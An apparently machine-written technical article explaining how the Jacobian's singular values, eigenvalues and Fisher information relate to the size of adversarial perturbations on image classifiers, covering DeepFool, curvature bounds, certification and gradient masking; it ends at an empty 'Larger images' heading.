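# How the spectrum of a neural network's Jacobian relates to the size and visibility of adversarial perturbations

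## What does the Jacobian of a network measure?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a neural network's output wrong. In the best-known cases, a faint pattern added to a photograph makes an image classifier (a network that sorts pictures into classes) put it in the wrong class, although the photograph looks the same to a person. *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (Berardino, Ballé and colleagues, 2017) recounts that in 2013 Szegedy and colleagues constructed changes that people could not perceive but that made networks grossly misclassify the objects.

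The Jacobian is the matrix that describes how strongly a network responds, at one input, to a small change in each direction. Direction matters as well as size, because random noise as strong as an adversarial perturbation usually does little harm. Researchers use the Jacobian to predict how large a successful perturbation has to be and, with less success, whether anyone would notice it. They use the word "spectrum" for three different sets of numbers derived from the Jacobian, and often discuss them as if they were one.

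### Images as vectors

A network receives an image as a list $x$ of $n$ numbers, one per pixel for a grey image and three for a colour one. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour images, $n$ is 3,072. A perturbation $d$ is another list of $n$ numbers, and the perturbed image is $x+d$.

The literature commonly uses two measures of the size of $d$. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute entry, which is the most that any one pixel changes. Two perturbations can have the same $\ell_2$ norm but very different $\ell_\infty$ norms. In a greyscale image of 10,000 pixels, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), shifting every pixel by 0.01 gives an $\ell_2$ norm of 1 and an $\ell_\infty$ norm of 0.01. Turning a single pixel from black to white makes both norms 1.

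Both norms are in pixel units, and neither measures visibility, which is how readily a person detects the change. Papers without human subjects often report the structural similarity index (SSIM) as a stand-in. SSIM compares two images one small window at a time on average brightness, contrast (the spread of the pixel values) and structure (whether the pixels of the two windows rise and fall together). It multiplies the three comparisons and averages the results over windows. Identical images score 1, and the score drops towards 0 or below as the shared structure disappears. Adding one constant to every pixel affects only the brightness term, whereas random noise of the same $\ell_2$ length also damages the structure term, so SSIM can distinguish perturbations with equal $\ell_2$ norms. Its designers meant it to track people's ratings of image quality, and it does so better on some collections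 of images than on others. An SSIM of 0.9 does not establish that a person would miss the change, which would require a detection experiment.

### The linear approximation

A classifier computes a score, called a logit, for each of $K$ classes. The vector $f(x)$ contains the $K$ logits for an image $x$. The partial derivative $\partial f_i/\partial x_j$ is the rate at which logit $i$ changes as pixel $j$ changes and the other pixels stay fixed. The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of these rates, with a row for each logit and a column for each pixel.

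To see what $J$ does to a perturbation, move from $x$ to $x+d$ along a straight line. At the point $x+td$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1, the chain rule gives the rate of change of the output as $J(x+td)\,d$. Adding up these rates over the whole path gives an exact statement:

$$f(x+d) - f(x) = \int_0^1 J(x+td)\,d\;dt.$$

If the Jacobian barely changes along the path, $J(x)$ can stand in for it everywhere, and the integral collapses to

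$$f(x+d) \approx f(x) + Jd.$$

The approximation is exact over a small region for ReLU networks, a common family. A ReLU unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. As long as the same units stay active, the network multiplies its input by a chain of weight matrices, with some rows set to zero, and adds a constant. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2020) uses the fact that the formula holds with equality while $x+d$ leaves the pattern of active units unchanged. A perturbation big enough to change the decision may fall outside that region. The Jacobian describes the network only locally, and this limitation applies to everything that follows.

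### Gain and singular values

If the input moves a small distance $\epsilon$ along a unit vector $v$, the output moves by about $\epsilon Jv$. The network therefore amplifies a small change along $v$ by a factor of about $\|Jv\|$, which we call the gain. A gain of 10 means that a change of $\ell_2$ length 0.01 in the image moves the output by about 0.1.

Which direction has the largest gain? Square it:

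$$\|Jv\|^2 = v^\top J^\top J\,v.$$

The matrix $J^\top J$ is symmetric and has $n$ rows and $n$ columns whatever the shape of $J$. A symmetric matrix always has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, directions that it only rescales, with real factors (the eigenvalues). Here none of the factors is negative, because each one equals a squared length. Name the eigenvectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$ and the eigenvalues $\sigma_1^2 \ge \sigma_2^2 \ge \dots$, and write any unit direction as a mixture $v = c_1v_1 + c_2v_2 + \dots$, where the squares of the $c_i$ sum to 1. Then

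$$\|Jv\|^2 = c_1^2\sigma_1^2 + c_2^2\sigma_2^2 + \dots,$$

which is a weighted average of the $\sigma_i^2$. The average is largest when all the weight sits on $\sigma_1^2$. So the largest gain is $\sigma_1$, and the direction that attains it is $v_1$. The numbers $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $J$, the $v_i$ are its right singular vectors, and the squared singular values are the eigenvalues of $J^\top J$.

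Random noise has little effect partly because the Jacobian has so few nonzero singular values. A CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,072 inputs but only 10 logits, so its Jacobian has at most 10 singular values above zero. At least 3,062 independent input directions therefore have no effect on the logits to first order. Averaged over random directions, the squared gain is the sum of the squared singular values divided by 3,072. Even if all ten were equal, the typical gain of a random direction would be only about 6 per cent of the largest. The tutorial for plenoptic, a software library for testing models of vision, includes a small linear model with 25 inputs and 10 outputs that readers can try by hand. Changing its input along any direction with eigenvalue zero does not change the output.

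The singular values measure changes in both the input and the output with the $\ell_2$ norm, so a leading right singular vector is the worst direction under that norm, but not necessarily under others. If the attacker's limit is on the $\ell_\infty$ norm instead, the strongest perturbation moves every pixel up or down by the full allowance. With $n$ pixels, there are $2^n$ such combinations to choose from. Roth and colleagues list this problem (finding the largest $\ell_2$ change in the output for a given $\ell_\infty$ change in the input) as NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that solves every case.

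### Eigenvalues of the Jacobian itself

An eigenvector of $J$ is a direction $v$ with $Jv = \lambda v$, so a small input change along $v$ changes the output by the same vector scaled by $\lambda$. This requires the output to have as many entries as the input. A CIFAR-10 classifier turns 3,072 numbers into 10, so its Jacobian has 10 rows and 3,072 columns, and $Jv$ cannot equal $\lambda v$ because $Jv$ has 10 entries and $v$ has 3,072. Such a Jacobian has singular values but no eigenvalues. In a paper on an ordinary image classifier, "the eigenvalues of the Jacobian" must therefore refer to something else, usually the eigenvalues of $J^\top J$ or of the Fisher information matrix described below.

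Networks that turn an image into another image of the same size do have square Jacobians. A segmentation network, which labels every pixel, can be one; a denoiser, which removes noise, is another. Eigenvalues and singular values both exist here, and they are easy to confuse. Take the matrix

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 10 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 2 and 1. The direction $(1,0)$ comes out as $(2,0)$, and the direction of $(10,-1)$ comes out unchanged. Going by the eigenvalues, one might expect this matrix to double a perturbation at most. For the singular values, compute

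$$J^\top J = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 20 \\ 20 & 101 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues are about 104.96 and 0.04. The largest gain is therefore about 10.2, five times the largest eigenvalue, and the direction that attains it is roughly $(0.19, 0.98)$, almost 80 degrees away from the leading eigenvector. The smallest gain is about 0.2, below both eigenvalues.

The discrepancy arises because the two eigenvectors are nearly parallel, about 6 degrees apart. The vector $(0,1)$ equals $10\cdot(1,0) - (10,-1)$, a difference of two long vectors that almost cancel. The matrix doubles the first and leaves the second unchanged, so they no longer nearly cancel, and the result is $(10,1)$. This output is about ten times as long as the input, although no eigenvalue exceeds 2.

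If $v$ is a real eigenvector of length 1 with eigenvalue $\lambda$, its gain is exactly $|\lambda|$, so the largest gain is at least $|\lambda|$. A large eigenvalue of this kind therefore guarantees that a strong direction exists. If the Jacobian is not symmetric, however, the largest gain can be large even when every eigenvalue is small, and the leading eigenvector need not be the strongest direction.

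Eigenvalues of a square Jacobian can also be complex. For example, a matrix that rotates every vector by 90 degrees, sending $(a,b)$ to $(-b,a)$, has eigenvalues $i$ and $-i$. It has no real eigenvector, because no real direction is mapped to a multiple of itself. Its singular values are both 1, since a rotation changes no lengths. *On the Matrix-Free Generation of Adversarial Perturbations for Black-Box Attacks* (Shibata, Hanaoka and colleagues, 2020) attacks a segmentation network along eigenvectors of its Jacobian. The paper acknowledges that this matrix is generally non-symmetric, that its leading eigenvalue may be complex, and that a complex-valued perturbation can't be added to an image. It therefore uses a solver meant for symmetric matrices, which returns only real values, and describes the result as an approximate solution. When the matrix is non-symmetric, the solver's output need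 not be an eigenvector.

If $J$ is symmetric, its eigenvectors are real and perpendicular and are also right singular vectors, and its singular values are the absolute values of its eigenvalues. Denoisers come closest to this case. The ideal denoiser outputs the average of all clean images that could lie behind the noisy one, and its Jacobian is proportional to the covariance matrix of those clean images, which is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. In *Jacobian-Aware Posterior Sampling for Inverse Problems*, Hen, Tirer and colleagues (2025) found negative eigenvalues and a significant departure from symmetry in the Jacobian of a denoiser trained on ImageNet photographs. *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians* (2026) acknowledges that a learned denoiser's Jacobian is not perfectly symmetric but treats its eigenvalues as real and positive. That simplification seems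 tolerable for a denoiser, because the ideal is at least known from theory, but the argument gives no reason to expect symmetry from a segmentation network.

### The Fisher information matrix

A classifier's logits are an intermediate product. The softmax function turns them into probabilities,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{e^{f_1} + \dots + e^{f_K}},$$

and it is natural to ask how fast the probabilities change, rather than the logits. The Fisher information matrix (FIM) answers this. In general it is the average of $g_k g_k^\top$ over classes, weighted by $p_k$, where $g_k$ is the gradient of $\log p_k$ with respect to the image. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, give the reason for caring about it. If $F$ is the FIM at $x$, then for small $d$ the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the class probabilities before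 and after the perturbation, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, is about $\tfrac12 d^\top F d$. For a fixed $\ell_2$ length, the leading eigenvector of $F$ changes the probabilities most.

The link to the logit Jacobian takes two lines. Differentiating $\log p_k$ gives $g_k = J^\top(e_k - p)$, where $e_k$ has a 1 in place $k$ and zeros elsewhere. Averaging $g_kg_k^\top$ then gives

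$$F = J^\top\left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right)J,$$

the form that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, derive. (Zhao and colleagues use a different middle matrix because their Jacobian is that of the probabilities; the resulting $F$ is the same.) The matrix in the middle is itself the FIM of the softmax distribution with respect to its logits. As *Beyond Softmax* (2025) proves, it has $p_i(1-p_i)$ on the diagonal and $-p_ip_j$ elsewhere.

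The middle matrix makes $F$ differ from $J^\top J$ in two ways, the first of which concerns direction. Adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and correspondingly, *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) shows that the middle matrix multiplied by a vector of ones gives zero. So the FIM of a classifier with $C$ classes always has rank below $C$, as *Model-centric Data Manifold* (2021) proves. For example, suppose a toy classifier with two input pixels and two classes has a logit Jacobian with rows $(5,1)$ and $(5,-1)$. Its largest gain is about 7.1, along $(1,0)$, but a step in that direction raises both logits equally and has no effect on the classification. The gain along $(0,1)$ is only 1.4, but a step in that direction raises one logit and lowers the other. The leading eigenvector of $F$ is therefore $(0,1)$, even though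 the leading right singular vector of $J$ is $(1,0)$.

The FIM also differs from $J$ in that it depends on the network's confidence. With two classes, the FIM has a single nonzero eigenvalue, equal to $p_1(1-p_1)$ times the squared length of the gradient of the logit difference. In the toy classifier, this eigenvalue is 1 when the two classes are equally likely and about 0.004 when the network gives one class a probability of 0.999, though $J$ is the same in both cases. The eigenvalue shrinks because softmax is nearly flat at confident predictions, while the logits remain just as sensitive to the image. How far the image must move before the decision changes depends on the logits and the winning class's lead. Zhang and colleagues' interpretation of a small eigenvalue at a confident prediction as a sign of a stable, robust region should therefore be treated with caution.

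Zhang and colleagues show that the largest singular value does bound the FIM from above, whose largest eigenvalue is at most $2\max_k p_k(1-p_k)\,\sigma_1^2$. The theorem in their main text omits the factor 2, but their appendix correctly includes it. The factor is needed because, with two equally likely classes, the middle matrix has largest eigenvalue $\tfrac12$, while $p_k(1-p_k)$ is $\tfrac14$.

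A second form of the FIM comes from research on human vision. Berardino and colleagues model an observer whose internal response to an image is $f(x)$ plus Gaussian noise, independent and of equal strength in every output. The gradient of the log-likelihood is then $J^\top$ times the noise, and averaging its product with its own transpose gives

$$F = J^\top J.$$

When the noise has identity covariance, the eigenvectors of the Fisher information matrix (FIM) are the right singular vectors of the Jacobian, and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) allows any constant noise covariance $\Sigma$. The FIM is then $J^\top\Sigma^{-1}J$, and the equivalence holds only if $\Sigma$ is a multiple of the identity. An eigen-distortion is an image change along the eigenvector that such a model predicts to be most or least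 noticeable. Experiments are needed to test whether people agree with the prediction. The paper uses $J$ for the FIM, not the Jacobian.

### Finding the leading direction without the matrix

Shibata and colleagues worked with images of 184,320 pixels. A square Jacobian of that size has about 34 billion entries, but its leading direction can be found from products of the matrix with vectors, without storing the entries.

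The basic method for finding $v_1$, the right singular vector with the largest singular value, is power iteration. It starts with a random image-sized vector $v$, computes $u = Jv$ and then $J^\top u$, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each round multiplies the component of $v$ along the $i$-th right singular vector by $\sigma_i^2$, so the component along $v_1$ outgrows the others and $v$ converges to $v_1$. The closer the top two singular values are, the more rounds this takes. Neural network software computes both products by automatic differentiation, using an ordinary backward pass for $J^\top u$ and a forward pass that carries derivatives along for $Jv$.

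In the two-by-two example, one round is almost enough. Starting from $(1,0)$, the two multiplications give $(4,20)$, which is about $(0.196, 0.981)$ when scaled to length 1. Without $J^\top$, the method finds the leading eigenvector, $(1,0)$, instead. Multiplying $(0,1)$ repeatedly by $J$ alone gives $(10,1)$, $(30,1)$, $(70,1)$ and so on, whose direction approaches $(1,0)$.

The distinction between eigenvectors and singular vectors matters to an attacker who can query a network but cannot see its internals. Such an attacker can approximate $Jv$ with two queries, as Shibata and colleagues do, by dividing the difference between $f(x+\epsilon v)$ and $f(x-\epsilon v)$ by $2\epsilon$. No similar method gives $J^\top u$ with so few queries. Queries alone are therefore better suited to finding eigenvectors of $J$ than to finding the direction the network amplifies most, which also requires $J^\top$.

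The same procedure works for the FIM, with the product $Fv$ in place of $J^\top Jv$. Zhao and colleagues compute $Fv$ by taking the gradient for each class, weighting it by the class's probability and the gradient's dot product with $v$, and summing. On ILSVRC-2012, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, they found a direct eigendecomposition intractable. Power iteration took about 48 seconds, or about 3 when they sampled classes according to their probabilities instead of summing over them all. Since $v$ and $-v$ have the same gain, the eigenvector doesn't determine which sign to use, so they choose the one that raises the network's loss. To find the least noticeable direction, Berardino and colleagues subtract the largest eigenvalue from the diagonal of the FIM, which makes the smallest eigenvalue the largest in absolute value, and then iterate again.

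## How large must a perturbation be to change a decision?

A classifier's decision changes when the logit of a rival class overtakes the logit of the predicted class. The size of the perturbation needed depends on the gap between the two logits and on how quickly a change to the image can shrink that gap. The Jacobian gives only the rate, so we cannot determine the size of a successful perturbation from its spectrum without also knowing the gap.

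### Margin divided by gain

Let $c$ be the class that the network predicts for the image $x$. Its margin over a rival class $k$ is $m_k = f_c(x) - f_k(x)$, which is positive for every rival. The gradient of this margin is the difference between two rows of the Jacobian,

$$w_k = \nabla f_c(x) - \nabla f_k(x) = J^\top(e_c - e_k).$$

To first order, a perturbation $d$ changes the margin to $m_k + w_k^\top d$. Bringing this to zero requires $w_k^\top d = -m_k$. Since $|w_k^\top d|$ is never more than $\|w_k\|_2\|d\|_2$ (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), $d$ must have a length of at least $m_k/\|w_k\|_2$. The perturbation $d = -m_k w_k/\|w_k\|_2^2$ has exactly that length and does the job. An attacker who doesn't care which wrong class comes out picks the cheapest rival, so the linearised least perturbation has length

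$$r = \min_{k\neq c}\frac{m_k}{\|w_k\|_2}.$$

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) derive this formula in *DeepFool* and build an attack on it. In the linear approximation, the boundary between $c$ and each rival class is flat. These boundaries enclose the region where the network predicts $c$, and $r$ is the distance from the image to the nearest boundary.

The nearest decision boundary need not be the one with the runner-up class. Suppose that a network's margin over "cat" is 2, with a gradient of norm 4, and its margin over "fox" is 1, with a gradient of norm 1. Fox has the second-highest score, but its boundary is at distance 1 and the cat boundary is at distance 0.5, so the smallest perturbation that changes the decision changes it to "cat".

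If the limit is on the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the best perturbation moves every pixel by the same amount, each in whichever direction lowers the margin. A change of $\epsilon$ per pixel then lowers the margin by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute entries of $w_k$, which is its $\ell_1$ norm. The distance becomes

$$r_\infty = \min_{k\neq c}\frac{m_k}{\|w_k\|_1}.$$

The $\ell_1$ norm appears because it is the dual of $\ell_\infty$, so it gives the most a linear function can change per unit of $\ell_\infty$ perturbation. The $\ell_2$ norm is its own dual. The NP-hard problem that Roth and colleagues list does not arise here, because a margin is a single number and each pixel contributes to it separately.

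The choice of norm can also change which class is nearest. Suppose a two-pixel image has a margin of 1 over each of two other classes, with margin gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.6)$. The distances to these classes are 1 and about 1.18 in the $\ell_2$ norm, but 1 and about 0.83 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, so the nearest class changes from the first to the second.

Real boundaries are not flat, so DeepFool applies the formula repeatedly. It linearises the network at the current image, steps to the nearest flat boundary, linearises again there, and stops when the decision changes. It then lengthens the total perturbation by 2 per cent to land clearly on the other side. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report that fewer than three steps were usually enough. They acknowledge that the procedure is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation, so the size of the perturbation it finds is only an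 upper limit on the smallest size that would change the decision.

DeepFool's perturbations had an average $\ell_2$ length of 0.2 times the image's own for a small convolutional network on MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.023 times for a stronger network on CIFAR-10 and 0.0019 times for GoogLeNet on ImageNet photographs. On the same CIFAR-10 network, perturbations from the fast gradient sign method were about five times as long. That method changes every pixel by the same amount in a single step, following the sign of the loss gradient. Part of the gap comes from the set-up. The sign method used one step size for the whole dataset, large enough to fool the network on 90 per cent of the images, so for many images the perturbation was larger than necessary. The method also suits the $\ell_\infty$ norm rather than $\ell_2$, and the factor fell to three when the comparison used $\ell_\infty$.

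### From length to pixels

On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, a perturbation of length 0.5 changes each value very little if it is spread evenly across an image. An ImageNet classifier typically receives $224\times224\times3 = 150{,}528$ numbers, and the square root of that is about 388, so each number changes by $0.5/388$, or about 0.0013. That is about a third of one level on the usual scale of 256 grey levels. An ordinary image file could not store this change, because every value would round back to its original.

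On a CIFAR-10 image, the same length comes to 0.009 per number, or 2.3 grey levels, so an $\ell_2$ length is hard to interpret without knowing the image size.

The example is close to measured values. For a photograph whose pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5, GoogLeNet's average of 0.0019 corresponds to a perturbation of length about 0.37, or about a quarter of a grey level per pixel value.

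### What the largest singular value guarantees

The formula for $r$ uses differences between rows of the Jacobian, not singular values. To connect the two, note that $e_c - e_k$ has length $\sqrt2$ and that $J^\top$ has the same largest gain as $J$. So $\|w_k\|_2 \le \sqrt2\,\sigma_1$ for every rival, and

$$r \;\ge\; \frac{\min_{k\neq c} m_k}{\sqrt2\,\sigma_1}.$$

*Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (Jakubovitz and Giryes, 2018) proves this inequality with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, in place of $\sigma_1$. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than $\sigma_1$, so the version with $\sigma_1$ is at least as tight. It can be considerably tighter, since the Frobenius norm is about 3.2 times as large as $\sigma_1$ when there are ten equal singular values.

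The bound is exact for a two-class network whose logits always change by equal and opposite amounts. For other networks it can be loose, partly because the direction that changes the logits most may raise them all together. The toy classifier of the previous section, with rows $(5,1)$ and $(5,-1)$, has $\sigma_1 = \sqrt{50}$, so the bound is $m/10$. But the difference between its rows is $(0,2)$, so the linear distance is $m/2$, five times the bound.

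The bound also combines the smallest margin with the largest gain, which may belong to different rivals. In the cat and fox example, the cat gradient has norm 4, so $\sigma_1$ is at least $4/\sqrt2$. The smallest margin is the fox's, which is 1. The bound is therefore at most 0.25, while the linear distance is 0.5.

A simpler reason not to use $\sigma_1$ alone as a measure of robustness is that it depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying all the logits by 10 multiplies every singular value and every margin by 10, but changes no decision and no least perturbation. Comparing singular values between two networks is therefore meaningless without their margins. Comparing them between images within one network makes more sense, but the margins vary there too, so only measurement can show how well eigenvalues predict the least perturbation.

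### When the boundary is not flat

Everything so far assumes that the Jacobian at the image stays accurate all the way to the decision boundary. Experiments with random noise give some reason to doubt this. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained networks to distinguish pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and attacked each image with a gradient-based method. For the median pair, the attack succeeded on about 90 per cent of test images. They then applied 2,000 random perturbations to each of these images. When the random perturbations were up to five times as long as the adversarial one, at least one changed the decision on 2.6 per cent of the images. When they were up to ten times as long, the figure was 41 per cent.

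They present this as evidence that random noise rarely points in an adversarial direction, and they prove that near a flat boundary the chance shrinks exponentially with the number of pixels. But 41 per cent is far too high for a flat boundary. In 3,072 dimensions, the component of a random perturbation towards the boundary is typically 1/55 of the perturbation's length. A random perturbation ten times as large as the smallest that changes the decision would therefore cross a flat boundary only if this component were at least 5.5 times its typical size. In 2,000 draws, that should happen for about 3 images in 100,000. Either the attack overestimated the smallest perturbation (an overestimate of 60 per cent would be enough) or the boundary curves towards the image in many directions. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

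The effect of bending is easy to calculate along a single line. Suppose the margin starts at $m$ and falls at rate $s$ as the image moves, and that the rate itself grows by $\kappa$ per unit of distance. After a distance $r$ the margin is

$$m - s\,r - \tfrac12\kappa r^2,$$

which reaches zero at

$$r = \frac{\sqrt{s^2 + 2\kappa m} - s}{\kappa}.$$

With a margin of 1 and a slope of 0.1, the distance is 10 without curvature and about 0.95 with $\kappa = 2$. The Jacobian at the image is the same in both cases, so the linear formula gives 10 for both and overestimates the second distance by a factor of about ten. If the slope is zero and the curvature is the same, the linear formula gives an infinite distance, but the actual distance is 1. A small Jacobian therefore does not prove that a network is robust.

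Curvature can also make an attack harder. With the same margin and slope but $\kappa = -0.01$, the margin never falls below 0.5 along that line. The linear formula is reliable when $2|\kappa| m$ is small compared with $s^2$, so it is most likely to mislead for images with a large margin and a gentle slope, which are also the images that look safest.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, turn this calculation into a theorem about the network's loss, the quantity that training minimises. They approximate the loss near an image by a quadratic and let $\nu$ be the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the pixels. The expression above becomes a lower bound on the smallest perturbation that changes the decision if we replace $\kappa$ with $\nu$, $s$ with the gradient's norm, and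 $m$ with the rise in loss needed for a mistake. Replacing $s$ instead with the size of the gradient's component along the Hessian's leading eigenvector gives an upper bound. The bounds are equal when the gradient is parallel to that eigenvector, as in the example with 0.95. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between the gradient and the eigenvector was 0.43 for an ordinary network, compared with about 0.02 for random directions.

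In a ReLU network, the logits are piecewise linear in the input, so their Hessian is zero almost everywhere. The decision boundary bends because units switch on and off as the input changes. The curvature paper captures this switching, which a second derivative at a single point would miss, by comparing the loss gradients at two images a finite distance apart.

This also weakens an argument by Jakubovitz and Giryes that shrinking the Jacobian flattens the boundary. They approximate the Hessian of each logit by the outer product of the logit's gradient with itself. In a ReLU network, such as the one they train on MNIST, the true Hessian is zero almost everywhere, while this product generally is not. Their measurements do show that the Jacobian changes on the way to the boundary. In an undefended MNIST network, its average Frobenius norm rose by about a third, from 0.14 at the original images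 to 0.188 at the images DeepFool had perturbed.

### How much does curvature matter in practice?

Comparing an attack that takes a single gradient step with one that recomputes the gradient at each of several steps tests whether the loss is close to linear over the allowed range. If it were linear, the extra steps would gain nothing. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues allowed changes of up to 4 grey levels per pixel on CIFAR-10. An ordinary network still classified 38 per cent of images correctly after the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step, but only 0.2 per cent after 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small gradient steps and pulls the result back within the limit. After fine-tuning on adversarial images, the figures were 61.0 and 56.9 per cent, which reduced the gap from about 38 percentage points to about 4.

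Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) found more support for the linear account in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with adversarial training and several kinds of gradient penalty, at many strengths, and attacked them with PGD. The average norm of a network's loss gradient almost determined the share of images whose classification the attack could change, regardless of the training method. They concluded that adversarial vulnerability is largely a first-order effect.

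The size of the attacks helps reconcile the two results. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues allowed a change of 0.5 per cent of the pixel range, or about 1.3 grey levels, which is less than a third of the allowance in the curvature experiment. A linear approximation should be more accurate over the shorter distance. The networks also differed, and many of theirs had gradient penalties, so attack size may not be the whole explanation. Their relation is also between averages over a test set, which can be predictable even when the distance for an individual image is not.

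To test whether low curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it, the curvature paper penalises curvature directly, without training on adversarial images. The penalty is the squared difference between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient a short distance away, along directions likely to have high curvature. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack of up to 8 grey levels per pixel.

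| Network and images | Ordinary training | Curvature penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| WideResNet, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |
| WideResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the penalty as on par with adversarial training. That is generous for ResNet-18, whose accuracy under attack is more than 7 points lower with the penalty than with adversarial training. Still, the penalty raised accuracy under attack from 0 to 36 per cent without training on any adversarial images, which is good evidence that curvature is more than a by-product. The result doesn't cleanly isolate curvature as the cause, because the penalty may also have changed the gradients and margins, and it lowered accuracy on clean images by more than 11 points.

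### Turning curvature into a proof

An attack can show only that a perturbation of some size changes the decision. Ruling out smaller perturbations requires a certificate, which is a proven lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary. The singular-value bound applies only to the linearised distance, so it needs an added limit on curvature to become a certificate.

Suppose that the curvature of the margin, in any direction and at any image, lies between $-\kappa$ and $\kappa$. No perturbation of length $r$ can push the margin below $m - \|w\|r - \tfrac12\kappa r^2$, so the image is safe up to the distance that the earlier formula gives with $s = \|w\|$. The same bound on curvature can also give an upper limit on the distance an attacker needs. Moving a distance $r$ straight down the gradient brings the margin to $m - \|w\|r + \tfrac12\kappa r^2$ or lower, so the margin reaches zero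 within a distance of $(\|w\| - \sqrt{\|w\|^2 - 2\kappa m})/\kappa$ if the square root is real. For the cat boundary above, with margin 2, gradient norm 4 and $\kappa = 2$, the true distance lies between 0.45 and 0.59, close to the linear estimate of 0.5. With margin 1, gradient norm 0.1 and the same $\kappa$, the bound guarantees safety up to a distance of 0.95 but gives no upper limit, because the square root is not real.

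Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, make fuller use of such curvature limits. They look for the boundary point nearest to the image by minimising half the squared distance plus a multiple $\eta$ of the margin. The margin may have many dips and bumps, but the squared distance curves upwards equally in every direction. If $\eta$ is small enough compared with the curvature limits, this upward curvature outweighs any downward curvature from the margin, so the sum is convex and standard optimisation finds the point that minimises it. Every permitted $\eta$ gives a valid lower bound on the distance, and the method keeps the largest. Sometimes the minimising point lies exactly on the boundary, in which case the bound is the true distance and the point is provably the closest adversarial image.

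Singla and Feizi derive the curvature limits for a network with two layers of weights. They show that the Hessian of a margin is built from the weights and depends on the image only through the second derivatives of the activation function. Smooth activations such as the sigmoid have bounded second derivatives, so inserting their extreme values gives limits that hold for every image. The theorem does not cover ReLU, which is not differentiable at zero, but they treat that case separately.

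On MNIST, the method found provably closest adversarial images for 44 per cent of cases with two layers, 23 per cent with three and 20 per cent with four. The curvature limit also served as a training penalty. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network provably classifies correctly under every perturbation up to a chosen size. Training with the penalty gave certified accuracies of 69.8, 57.8 and 53.2 per cent for the three depths, compared with about 45 per cent at each depth for interval-bound propagation, which tracks ranges of values through the layers.

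These are small networks on an easy dataset, and the results get worse with depth. Without the penalty, deep networks can have curvature limits so large that the certified distance is close to zero. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) addresses this by computing the limit layer by layer, which scales better. It demonstrates the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which is still far from certifying a large ImageNet classifier.

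### Gradient masking

Some defences make the gradient small or useless without moving the decision boundary. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner study defences whose design causes this. They adopt an earlier definition of gradient masking, under which a defence masks its gradients if they are not useful for generating adversarial examples. A defence can do this by including steps that have no derivative or an unhelpful one, or by randomising the network or its input so that the gradient changes at every query.

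Softmax provides the simplest example. With two classes, the norm of the loss gradient is the norm of the margin gradient times the probability of the wrong class. For a margin of 2 and a margin gradient of norm 4, this is about 0.48. Multiplying the logits by 100 raises the margin to 200 and the norm of its gradient to 400, but leaves the boundary 0.5 away. The probability of the wrong class falls to about $e^{-200}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed loss gradient is then zero, so an attack that follows it cannot move the input. Dividing the margin by the norm of its gradient still gives 0.5.

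Working with logits fixes this case but not the others. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues recount that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated masked-gradient defences by using differentiable networks to approximate the gradients. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) describes networks that seem to learn to mask their gradients even without a design feature that would cause it, and treats masking as a matter of degree.

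A few checks can expose gradient masking. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists signs of healthy gradients. Attacks that use gradients should do better than attacks that don't, more steps or a larger perturbation limit should raise the success rate, and an attack with no limit should always succeed. A failed check doesn't always mean the network is at fault. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the fast gradient sign method could not fool their ordinary networks on some images in certain datasets, however large the step, which may be due more to the attack than to the networks.

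Masking remains a problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) re-examined a recent defence and found that two existing tests would have given strong evidence against its original evaluation. A plot of the loss around an image showed a spiky surface with many local minima. Holding the defence's random choices fixed made the surface much smoother, though a significant local minimum remained. A Jacobian computed at one point on such a spiky surface gives almost no information about the distance to the decision boundary.

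### Larger images

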